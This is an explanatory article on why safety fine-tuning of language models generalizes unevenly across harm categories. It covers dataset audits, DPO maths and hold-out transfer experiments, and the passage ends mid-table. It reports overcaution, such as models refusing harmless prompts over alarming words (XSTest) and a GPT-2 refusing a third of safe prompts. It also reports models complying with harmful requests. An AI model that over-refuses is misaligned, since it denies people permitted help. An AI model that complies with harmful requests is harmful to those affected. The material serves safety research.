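# Uneven Generalization of Safety Training Across Categories of Harm

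## What safety training teaches and what a harm category is

Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to handle harmful requests safely, either by refusing them or by giving an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. Developers show the model example requests with good answers, or with pairs of answers in which the better one is marked, and rely on it to generalize to requests outside those examples. How well it generalizes depends a good deal on the kind of harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories. The models withheld what the user wanted in 95% of cases on violent crimes but only 47% on specialised advice (medical, legal or financial guidance). Some of that gap may be a fault, but some is probably deliberate, since few people want a chatbot that refuses every question about a lease or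 a prescription.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The pretrained model writes fluently but has not been specifically trained to decline requests. That training comes afterwards, usually in three steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests and answers they consider good, then train the model to reproduce those answers. For a harmful request, a good answer might be a short refusal that points the user to a more useful resource.

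Preference training comes next. A model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human or another AI system marks which one is better or less harmful. A collection of such pairs is a preference dataset. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released one with 166,800 comparisons in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Much of it has separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, because an answer such as a flat refusal can be harmless but useless.

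The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model, a second network that learns from the recorded preferences to score any answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Ji and colleagues instead use two scorers, one for helpfulness and one for harm, so that the model learns to be as helpful as it can while keeping harm under a limit.

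Early safety training mostly taught models to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead trained a model to give safe completions, answers that help as far as they safely can. This model was more helpful than an otherwise comparable model trained to refuse, and at least as safe in every harm category they reported. An evaluator who counts only refusals would misjudge such a model.

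The training signal often contains no category names. Ji and colleagues labelled their answers with 19 kinds of harm, but their harm scorer is trained only on which of two answers is more harmful and whether each one is harmful. The language model therefore has to form any grouping of harms from the examples and from what it learned in pretraining.

A model seems to learn a lot about harm before safety training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations detected moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, including the earliest. However, the internal direction that separates refused from answered requests in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart before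 safety training, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. This evidence comes from one model, but it suggests that post-training teaches a model to refuse requests whose harm it mostly understood already. A model could therefore understand a harm well and still not have learned to refuse requests involving it.

### Where the categories come from

A harm taxonomy is a list of harms with a definition for each, and a harm category is one entry in it. Dataset builders use the taxonomy to decide what prompts to write, and evaluators use it to break down a model's results by category. Guard models are separate classifiers that label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless, and they use the taxonomy to report which categories of harm they detect.

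There is no agreed list of harm categories. The closest to a standard is the set of 12 hazards in the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, adopts the MLCommons scheme but notes that several organisations still keep their own. The 14 categories in Li and colleagues' study come from Meta's Llama Guard 3. OpenAI's safe-completion work presents its results under four headings (illicit, erotic, hate and sensitive), and more than half of its prompts fall under "illicit". Labels also differ within a single kind of harm. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) compare a hate-speech collection that sorts text into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous with another that sorts it into hate, abusive and neutral. Converting one set of labels into the other would require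 judging the texts again.

People define harm categories for practical reasons as well as principled ones. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built small guard models for a Brazilian company and reduced the 12 MLCommons hazards to seven categories. They merged child sexual abuse and weapons into broader categories partly because each had too little public training data to support its own. They also broadened "specialised advice" into "harmful advice", which differs from "illicit acts" in that the text is written as guidance rather than as instructions for a crime. They kept self-harm separate because its signals did not combine cleanly with those of any other hazard, although public data on it is also sparse, which left the classifiers with few examples to learn from.

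Overlap between harm categories is hard to avoid. Ji and colleagues report that their annotators struggled to find distinct categories, and that finer categories made this harder. For example, their labels for economic crime and white-collar crime correlate at 0.55.

A model need not group harms the same way. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) gives one indication of this. It grouped benchmark prompts by numerical representations of their meaning and found six moderately well separated clusters (a silhouette score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect), which a language model then named from an existing human taxonomy. Those clusters describe the prompts, whereas Li and colleagues studied something closer to the models' own behaviour. When they compared how models phrase their refusals, the 14 categories merged into five groups. Violent and sexual crimes went together,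 as did most non-violent misuse, while intellectual property, specialised advice, and suicide and self-harm each formed a separate group.

A poor score on "privacy" does not necessarily mean that a model handles all privacy requests poorly. It might reliably refuse to help steal card numbers, which resembles fraud, but readily help someone find out where a former partner now lives.

### Stated or inferred, words or meaning

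Two distinctions run through most of the evidence on uneven safety training, and writers often blur them.

Explicit harm is stated openly in a request or answer, while a reader must infer implicit harm from context, implication or consequence. *AERIC* (2026), a method for monitoring dialogue, is based on the observation that unsafe meaning in a conversation may depend less on any toxic phrase than on the context and where the exchange is heading. In a well-known test question, a user says they have just lost their job and then asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), several chatbots offered sympathy about the job and then listed bridges. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that 15 models gave safe responses 95–100% of the time on average when a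 harmful aim was stated, and 40–60% when they had to infer it.

The other distinction is between lexical cues, which are words or phrases that sound dangerous whatever the sentence means, and semantic harm, which lies in what a text means or does. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary and found that an early Llama 2 model answered a question about where to buy a can of coke with a warning about illegal drugs. They called the problem lexical overfitting. Newer models are still sensitive to alarming words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added a single alarming word, unrelated to the request, to the end of prompts that eight models had previously answered. Refusals rose in every model, by between 10 and 49 percentage points. The prompts came from a harmful set, so the extra refusals were arguably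 the right outcome, even though an irrelevant word triggered them.

Crossing words with meaning gives four cells. The Python question is adapted from *XSTest*; the others are illustrations.

| | Harmless meaning | Harmful meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming words** | "How do I kill a Python process?" | "How do I steal a car?" |
| **Plain words** | "How do I get to the airport?" | "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" |

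A model that had learned only vocabulary would refuse everything in the top row and answer everything in the bottom row, while one that had learned only meaning would refuse the right-hand column. Real models fall in between. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested all four cells and found that both words and meaning predict refusal, and that meaning predicts it more strongly.

Explicit harm is different from alarming words, though the two often occur together because people who state a harmful aim openly usually name the harm. The flatmate question is fully explicit but contains no frightening word. A text can also contain an alarming word when its harm is only implicit, as in "My neighbour's dog killed my roses. Which human foods are bad for dogs?" The lexical cue "killed" refers to the roses, and the reader has to infer the possible harm to the dog. The distinction between explicit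 and implicit harm applies only to harmful text, whereas lexical cues are also common in harmless text, where they cause over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

Whether a request is harmful also depends on its purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark of matched prompts, keeps the underlying task fixed and varies only the intent, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Topic alone cannot distinguish these versions, so a model that judges cybersecurity requests by topic will either treat them as dangerous and fail defenders or treat them as ordinary work and help intruders.

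### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the improvement on one category that comes from training on another. Researchers measure it by testing the model on a held-out category, which is one left out of training.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 60% of privacy prompts before safety training. After training on fraud examples alone, the figure is 40%. After training on privacy examples instead, it is 10%. Fraud training has removed 20 points of failure where direct training removes 50, and the transfer ratio is the one divided by the other:

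transfer ratio = (60 − 40) / (60 − 10) = 20 / 50 = 0.4

A ratio of 1 would mean that fraud examples improve privacy protection as much as privacy examples do. A ratio of 0 would mean they have no effect on it, and a negative ratio would mean they make it worse. There is no reason to expect the effect to be the same in both directions, so privacy examples might help prevent fraud much more, or much less, than fraud examples help protect privacy.

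The ratio is a fair comparison only if both training runs use a similar number of examples of similar quality. It becomes unstable when direct training barely works. If privacy training cut failures only from 60% to 55%, any other training that did the same would score a perfect 1, even though the model would still fail more than half the time. An unusable model can also get a high ratio. If fraud training made the model refuse everything, privacy failures would fall to zero and the ratio would be 60/50, or 1.2.

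For that reason, a transfer experiment should test harmless prompts too. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found practically no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open models between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones, so measuring one rate does not replace measuring the other. One of the models, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless prompts but still complied with 12% of the harmful ones.

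### Five reasons a category can look weak

A model may do badly on one category because it saw too few examples. Sometimes the shortage is clear. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either African language, so any protection there has to transfer from somewhere else. Usually the cause is less certain. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people than against attacks on prominent racial and religious groups. Thin training data would produce that pattern, but so would other things, and an audit of answers cannot show which is responsible. The direct test is to add examples, change nothing else, and see whether the score changes.

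Alternatively, the model may not recognise the harm. It may miss the link between the lost job and the bridges, or lack the medical knowledge to see that some advice is dangerous. More refusal examples would do little to fix this.

A model may also recognise the harm and help anyway. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested this with 2,902 queries to assistants of the kind built into smart glasses. They recorded whether each of ten models refused, and separately asked it what the user was trying to do, who might get hurt and how. Models often identified the harm correctly but had still helped with it. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's view that refusal is added later and draws on only part of what a model knows. However, asking a model whether an action could hurt someone prompts it to look for harm, which it may not do when it is simply answering the user, so the test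 probably gives an upper bound on how often models recognise harm in ordinary use.

A company may also leave a category weakly protected on purpose. When Röttger and colleagues told the French company Mistral that one of its models complied with unsafe prompts, the company added a release note describing the model as intentionally unmoderated. Most cases are less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused high-risk questions about suicide methods and all answered very low-risk factual ones, but they differed on questions of intermediate risk, such as the easiest way to buy a firearm in the United States. The three companies may have intended different policies, or they may have intended the same policy and one model failed to follow it. An outsider cannot tell which without a published policy to compare the answers against.

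Finally, the problem may lie in the measurement rather than the model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open models through five safety benchmarks and swapped the benchmarks' prompts and scoring methods. In one set of answers, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated about 12% unsafe. They also checked whether categories with the same name rank models in the same order across benchmarks. Fraud rankings largely agree, with an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy the correlation is only 0.29, well below the 0.69 between a benchmark's privacy ranking and its own rankings for other harms. The analysis is exploratory and matches categories by label only, but it suggests that a model's privacy ranking depends more on which benchmark is used than on how the model handles privacy.

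## What preference datasets cover and why gaps matter

A shortage of training examples is the easiest of these explanations to check, because several preference datasets are public and anyone can count what they contain. Hate speech and general lawbreaking make up a large share of the public data, while child abuse and animal cruelty make up very little, and self-harm does not always have its own category. The best-known datasets date from 2022 to 2024, which is old by the field's standards, but researchers still train on them. The major AI companies keep most of their safety data private, so audits of public data can only suggest what commercial models were trained on.

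### Where the prompts come from

Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, compared two replies and marked the more harmful one. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm, to get more varied conversations. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, grouping the prompts by meaning into ten topics: violence, theft, drugs, other crimes, pranks, privacy, sex, racism, swearing and insults, and irrelevant questions, such as whether time flows only forward.

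Neither self-harm nor fraud is among the ten topics. Prompts on both may be included in larger topics, since the researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance with this method. A topic can also cover less than its name suggests. The three privacy prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues give as examples all ask for the home address or phone number of a prominent person. If the rest are similar, a model could train on all the privacy prompts without seeing a request about a former partner or a flatmate.

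*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took opening questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and from a second safety collection. A small model, Alpaca-7B, answered each question several times, and crowdworkers checked every answer against 14 harm categories. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but it counts each pair once for every worker who labelled it. Only 99,734 pairs are distinct, and they cover 16,851 distinct prompts, with about six answers per prompt. The extra answers give a model more examples of good and bad responses to the same question, but no new kinds of request.

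Several of the same researchers at Peking University then built PKU-SafeRLHF, with 44,600 prompts and 19 categories. This time language models wrote 78% of the prompts. For each category, Ji and colleagues wrote safety guidelines and picked 30 example questions, then asked a model for new questions that would break the guidelines at three levels of harm, from minor to severe. In principle, this method lets a developer generate as many prompts as they want for a rare harm.

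This method may cover implicit harm less well. It starts with plainly harmful questions, and a later step adds a backstory that often states the user's motive. For example, in a question about secretly dumping industrial wastewater, the added sentence has the user complain about the cost of treating it. The backstory makes the prompt longer and more varied, but also makes the harmful aim more obvious. A dataset built this way probably contains few requests like the one about the lost job and the bridges.

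### How the examples spread across harms

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that BeaverTails under-represents child abuse and animal abuse compared with violence. They make a similar admission about PKU-SafeRLHF and plan to add data for its rarer categories. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for economic crime and white-collar crime but none for self-harm, and its definitions mention suicide only as a possible result of psychological harm. As a result, its labels can't be used to count the prompts that concern self-harm.

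In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in the data used for testing. They drew up a list of 44 topics and used GPT-4 to sort the prompts from ten earlier safety datasets into it. Four of the researchers read every prompt that fitted no topic and revised the list until they agreed it needed no more changes. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and computer intrusion were heavily represented, while self-harm, crimes involving animals and leaks of personal information were rare. There were about three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm.

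These ten datasets are tests, so they don't show what any model was trained on, but a gap in the tests can hide a gap in the training data. If self-harm has a third as many prompts as fraud, a rise in the self-harm failure rate moves the average score only a third as far as the same rise for fraud. In response, Xie and colleagues built a new test of 440 prompts, with ten for each topic. They had to write many of the prompts themselves because some topics had fewer than ten usable prompts in the ten datasets combined.

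Newer datasets often repeat the pattern, partly because they reuse the older material. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, merged and cleaned PKU-SafeRLHF and the Anthropic data, then sorted the prompts into 11 harm categories plus a remainder. Two categories, illegal activity and hate, harassment or violence, account for 53% of the prompts. Seven of the 11 account for less than 5% each and 14% together. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, also took their conversations from older collections, BeaverTails and the 2024 dataset WildGuardMix. Two examples can't represent every recent dataset, but they show how a gap from 2022 or 2023 can end up in a model trained in 2026.

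### What the labels record

The number of examples in a category is a poor measure of coverage if the labels are unreliable. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, where chance agreement would be about 50%. Ji and colleagues had more trouble at first, when workers judged safety and ranked the answers in one step. Workers and researchers disagreed about topics such as marijuana and gun control, and about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful. Asking workers to go through the 14 categories before ranking anything raised agreement by about 15% in quality checks.

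Agreement between different groups of reviewers looks much higher in PKU-SafeRLHF, at 82–88%. But this figure is not comparable with 61%, because the human annotators could see labels suggested by GPT-4, and Ji and colleagues do not separate safety judgements from rankings. The agreement figures for both datasets also cover the data as a whole, so they would hide a category where people disagree unusually often.

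The answer that annotators prefer may also be bad, because they only choose the better of two. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred the final answer as more harmless. Only 11.8% of these answers were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question, and 43.7% were harmful. These judgements are subjective. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but the overall proportions hardly changed.

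Kumar and colleagues found an even higher rate in PKU-SafeRLHF. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, they rated 82.2% of the preferred answers in their sample unsafe. They also rated 87.2% of the rejected answers in the Anthropic data safe. The second figure is less alarming because their sample appears to include the helpfulness part of the dataset, where a harmless answer can easily lose to a more useful one. When they kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, 10,931 of 92,840 pairs remained, or about 12%.

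Models can learn a dataset's flaws as well as its intended lesson. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on the Anthropic data. A version of GPT-2 refused almost nothing when trained on the helpful part alone. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts and also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, up from 0.1%, often in sentences in which the model claimed not to understand the question. One would expect this if nearly half of the preferred answers fail to respond properly, although the model may also have learned to refuse prompts that contain certain words.

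### How a missing category drops out of the loss

Both Kumar and colleagues and Chehbouni and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of the kind that skips the reward model. Call the prompt x, the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss:

L = −average over all pairs of log σ(β × m)

m = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)]

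The terms have the following meanings:

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.
- m is the margin. The first bracket is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and the second is the same amount for the rejected answer.
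- β controls how far the model moves from the reference. A larger β means that a smaller margin is enough to make the loss low. Both teams used 0.1.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which one can read as the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen answer.

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises m to 20, β × m is 2, σ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Small changes in the probabilities of a hundred words can add up to a margin of 20, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words.

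This formula has no term for safety. If both answers in a pair are harmful, the loss falls when the less harmful one becomes more likely relative to the other. Neither answer is a refusal, so training on the pair does not directly teach the model to refuse.

To see what happens to a missing category, split the average by category. If pₖ is the share of pairs in category k and Lₖ is the average loss on those pairs, then

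L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

A category with no preference pairs contributes nothing to the loss, so the loss is the same whether the model handles that category well or badly. The reference model enters the formula only through the prompts and answers in the data, so the loss also does not keep the model's behaviour on missing categories close to where it started.

Behaviour on a missing category can still change, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a training step on fraud pairs changes the parameters by a small amount Δ. The effect on some answer to a self-harm prompt is approximately

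change in log π(y|x) ≈ g · Δ

where g is the gradient, a list of how sensitive that log-probability is to each parameter. If y is a safe answer and the fraud step moves the parameters in a direction that also makes y more likely, the product is positive and there is transfer. If the two directions are unrelated, the product is near zero and nothing much happens. It can also be negative, in which case fraud training makes the safe answer less likely. In an imaginary model with a separate set of parameters for every prompt, the product would always be zero, and a missing category would stay exactly as it was. Real models share a great deal, but the loss does not tell us how much any two categories share.

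### The coverage condition

Preference-learning theory has a more formal version of this point, called a coverage condition. Let q(x, y) be how often a prompt and answer should come up when a well-trained model is in use, and d(x, y) how often they come up in the training data. The data cover that use if there is some finite number C for which

q(x, y) / d(x, y) ≤ C, for every prompt and answer that can come up in use

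A small C means that nothing is much more common in use than in training. The ratio can also be applied loosely to whole categories. In Kumar and colleagues' data, malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts, a ratio of 5.6. If a category appears in use but never in training, the denominator is zero and C is infinite.

The coverage condition is needed because training can favour a good model over a bad one only if their losses on the data differ. Suppose two models behave identically except on self-harm requests, which one answers safely and the other dangerously. If the data contain no self-harm pairs, both models have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on the starting model and on shared parameters. Poor coverage therefore removes a guarantee of good behaviour, but it does not mean the model will behave badly.

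A preference dataset needs to cover answers as well as prompts. Suppose a dataset includes messages from suicidal users, but both answers in every pair are flat refusals. The dataset then covers the prompts but lacks the supportive reply a developer would want. Methods that have the model write new answers during training can partly fill this gap, because a reward model scores answers that were never in the dataset. The reward model still has to score those answers correctly, so some of the coverage problem moves to the data used to train it.

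DPO has no separate reward model, but the model it trains can be used as one. Its implicit reward, β × [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with separately trained reward models. The implicit reward fitted the training data about as well, but was less accurate at picking the preferred answer when the test data came from a different distribution. The average gap was only a few percentage points, which is a reason for some caution about DPO but hardly enough to explain large failures in particular categories.

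Kumar and colleagues show that good results on familiar data can be a poor guide to safety on other data. They trained three open models with standard DPO and tested them on unused pairs from the same dataset, where the models assigned a higher probability to the chosen answer in 84–89% of cases. On three outside benchmarks, the same models gave harmful answers to 23.5% of prompts on average, and Qwen3-8B did so for 46% of the prompts in one benchmark. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things. But the team also compared five training methods, which differed by only about three percentage points on familiar pairs, while their average rates of harmful answers on the outside benchmarks ranged from 10% to 23.5%. The results on familiar pairs therefore gave little indication of which method was safest.

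### Fifty pairs in ten thousand

If 0.5% of the pairs in a 10,000-pair dataset concern self-harm, the dataset has 50 such pairs. Training usually proceeds in small batches, and with 32 pairs in each (the size Kumar and colleagues used), about 85% of batches would contain no pairs about self-harm.

Those 50 pairs may also be less varied than their number suggests. If each prompt supplies six pairs, they come from only eight or nine prompts. Some labels will also be wrong. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each annotator picks it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to the 61% agreement in BeaverTails gives p ≈ 0.73, so about 13 of the 50 labels would be wrong. If the data resemble the pairs that Kumar and colleagues filtered, only about six of the 50 would have a clearly safe chosen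 answer and a clearly unsafe rejected one.

DPO corrects slightly for rarity. A pair's influence on the next training step is proportional to σ(−β × m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. It is 0.5 for a pair the model has not yet learned and about 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 20. If the pairs are otherwise equally influential, 50 unlearned self-harm pairs would provide about 2% of the total influence once the model has learned the other 9,950 pairs to a margin of 20, up from 0.5% at the start.

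A developer could go further and give every category equal weight. With 14 categories, self-harm's share of the loss would rise from 0.5% to 1/14, or about 7%, which means counting each self-harm pair roughly 14 times. Training would then penalize mistakes on those pairs much more heavily.

The extra weight adds no new information, however. The model would still see the same eight or nine prompts, and might memorise them rather than learn what they have in common. The 13 wrong labels would also count 14 times each. Training would become noisier too. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same statistical precision, which is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If the other 13 categories are all the same size, equal weighting cuts it from 10,000 to about 5,300, a loss of almost half caused by one rare category.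 If a few large categories dominate the data, they would also lose much of their influence, and the model might perform worse on them.

Equal weighting is not entirely neutral, because the weight a harm gets depends on how the list's creators divided the categories. Under the 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF, economic crime and white-collar crime would each get a full share, although they overlap heavily, and self-harm would get no share of its own. Splitting a category in two doubles its weight relative to the others. A developer might do better to weight categories by how often users raise them and how bad a failure would be, though both are hard to estimate.

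Collecting more data avoids some of these problems but costs more. Bringing self-harm up to 1/14 of the dataset would take about 715 new pairs. If cleaning kept only 12% of the raw pairs, as in the work of Kumar and colleagues, the developer would need to start with about 6,000. A careful developer should have to discard far fewer, but experts need to review responses to people at risk of suicide, which is slow and expensive.

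Another option is to describe a missing category in words. Jiang and colleagues built a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input alongside each conversation. During training they added, removed and reworded categories in the policy while reusing the same conversations, so that the model had to use the policy text. On DynaBench, a benchmark for judging conversations under changing policies, it reached an F1 score of 75.8%, a measure that balances missed harms against false alarms. This is better than having no way to add a category, but the model still makes many mistakes, and a written definition helps only if someone has noticed that the category is missing.

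### What an audit cannot show

An audit counts examples, but their number is only one influence on how a model behaves. Kumar and colleagues provide an unusually direct comparison. They took versions of three open models that others had modified to remove their tendency to refuse, trained them with standard DPO, and measured harmful answers by category on the outside benchmarks. The table omits prompts that fit no harm category.

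| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers after standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% |
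| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Rarer categories tend to fare worse. In categories with less than 5% of the training prompts, 29.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 16.5% in the rest. But there are large exceptions. Illegal activity has about 12 times as many training prompts as adult sexual content but a slightly higher failure rate, and child sexual abuse, the rarest category, had no harmful answers. Excluding child sexual abuse strengthens the rank correlation between training share and failure rate from about −0.3 to about −0.8.

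The zero may be due to safe behaviour transferring from other categories, or a few dozen examples may have been enough for a harm that is easy to recognise. The models may also never have complied with these requests, even before training. Before DPO they gave harmful answers to 73–94% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark, but Kumar and colleagues do not break those figures down by category, so we cannot tell how much training changed the models' behaviour in this category.

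The high failure rates are ambiguous too. Political campaigning and professional advice are rare in the data, but people also disagree about what counts as harmful in these areas, and a count of training prompts cannot separate the effects of scarcity from those of unclear standards. The filter may have made these categories rarer. It screened for dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment, so it could easily have passed an overconfident legal answer as safe and then discarded the pair for lacking an unsafe answer.

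The training method also matters. Kumar and colleagues also trained the same models on the same data in a different order, starting with the pairs where the model's own answer was already closest to the safe one. They trained in three stages and updated the reference model after each. Harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. Both rates fell by about three quarters, so harmful answers remained about 1.7 times as common in the rare categories. The models refused almost none of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*. An audit of category counts would have produced the same result for both sets of models, since the counts did not change.

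## Training on some harms and testing on others

Experiments that leave some harms out of the training data directly test how much safety training carries over to them, which an audit cannot show. Researchers have run such experiments since 2024, and the models have usually become safer on the missing harms too. The size of the effect varies a lot, and the largest came from a model that had also started refusing most harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

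### Removing the privacy examples

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) worked with vision-language models, which take an image and a text question as input. Their safety dataset, VLGuard, has 2,000 training images in four categories: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. For the hold-out test, they removed everything related to privacy, drew 500 of the remaining images, added 5,000 ordinary helpful examples and fine-tuned an open model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B. For a second model, they drew 500 images at random from the whole dataset.

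Each model responded to harmful images, and a response counted as a failure if it contained none of a list of standard refusal phrases. Before safety training, LLaVA failed on 73% of the harmful images across all categories. The model trained without privacy examples failed on none of the privacy images.

A score of zero is hard to interpret, though. Training on all of VLGuard cut failures on harmful images to 0.2% overall, so the test was easy for any model that had seen this kind of data and could hardly have revealed a gap between privacy and the other categories. LLaVA had probably also learned something about privacy earlier. It is built on Vicuna, a language model that already had some safety training, and Zong and colleagues found that adding vision weakened the effect of that training. Vicuna complied with 9.5% of the unsafe prompts in *XSTest*, and LLaVA with 26.5%. Training on the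 500 images may have partly restored the earlier behaviour, including on privacy.

In another experiment in the same paper, the team trained LLaVA on a text-only safety dataset, with the same 5,000 helpful examples. Failures on harmful text requests fell from 6.5% to zero, but failures on harmful images fell only from 73% to 57%. On a test that displays the harmful request as writing inside a picture, failures fell only from 90% to 87%. Safety training therefore generalized well to a new harm in a familiar format but poorly to familiar kinds of harm in a new format. A hold-out test that changes only the category of harm may miss the harder problem of generalizing to new formats.

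### Global and local harms

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, divided harms by culture instead of topic. Native speakers of eight languages were paid to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language and to label each one "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if fully understanding it takes cultural or historical knowledge. For example, a question about suicide is global, while a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an Indigenous group in the Philippines, should not be educated is local.

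The team took 50 global and 50 local prompts in each language and had a language model rephrase them to expand the training set. They trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, a multilingual model, in six of the languages, with safety examples making up about 15% of the data. The safety examples covered only global harms for one version, only local harms for another, and both for the third. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the results for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The starting rates are calculated from the percentage reductions that Aakanksha and colleagues report.

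| Safety examples | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Each kind of training helped with both kinds of harm. The transfer ratio is 0.83 from global to local and 1.18 from local to global, so local examples reduced global harms more than global examples did. The model trained on both did worse than the local-only model on both tests. Local harms may be harder to recognise, so that a model that learns to catch them also catches the easier global ones. That could explain the transfer ratios, but if it were right, adding global examples should have done little damage.

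The ranking may not be reliable. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the three versions were within two percentage points of each other on each test. Human annotators judged 30.5% of the main DPO model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 judged 14.4% harmful, and the two agreed on about 80% of answers. That disagreement is larger than any difference between the three versions. The averages also don't show some differences between languages. In French, DPO training increased harmful answers to local prompts.

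### Training on harassment or crime alone

A stricter test is to train on a single harm. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, an open pretrained model, to follow instructions but gave it no safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92% of the test prompts.

They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful ones and half about safety. In the broad version, the 500 safety examples covered many harms. Of the two narrow versions, one covered only harassment and the other only illegal acts. A larger model wrote the safe answers by criticising and revising harmful ones according to a short constitution. The team ran the experiment with four constitutions, each based on a different ethical outlook, and tested every model on 240 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful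 requests. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. The table shows the rates of harmful answers, averaged across the four constitutions.

| Test category | Before safety training | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Illegal activities | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
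| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
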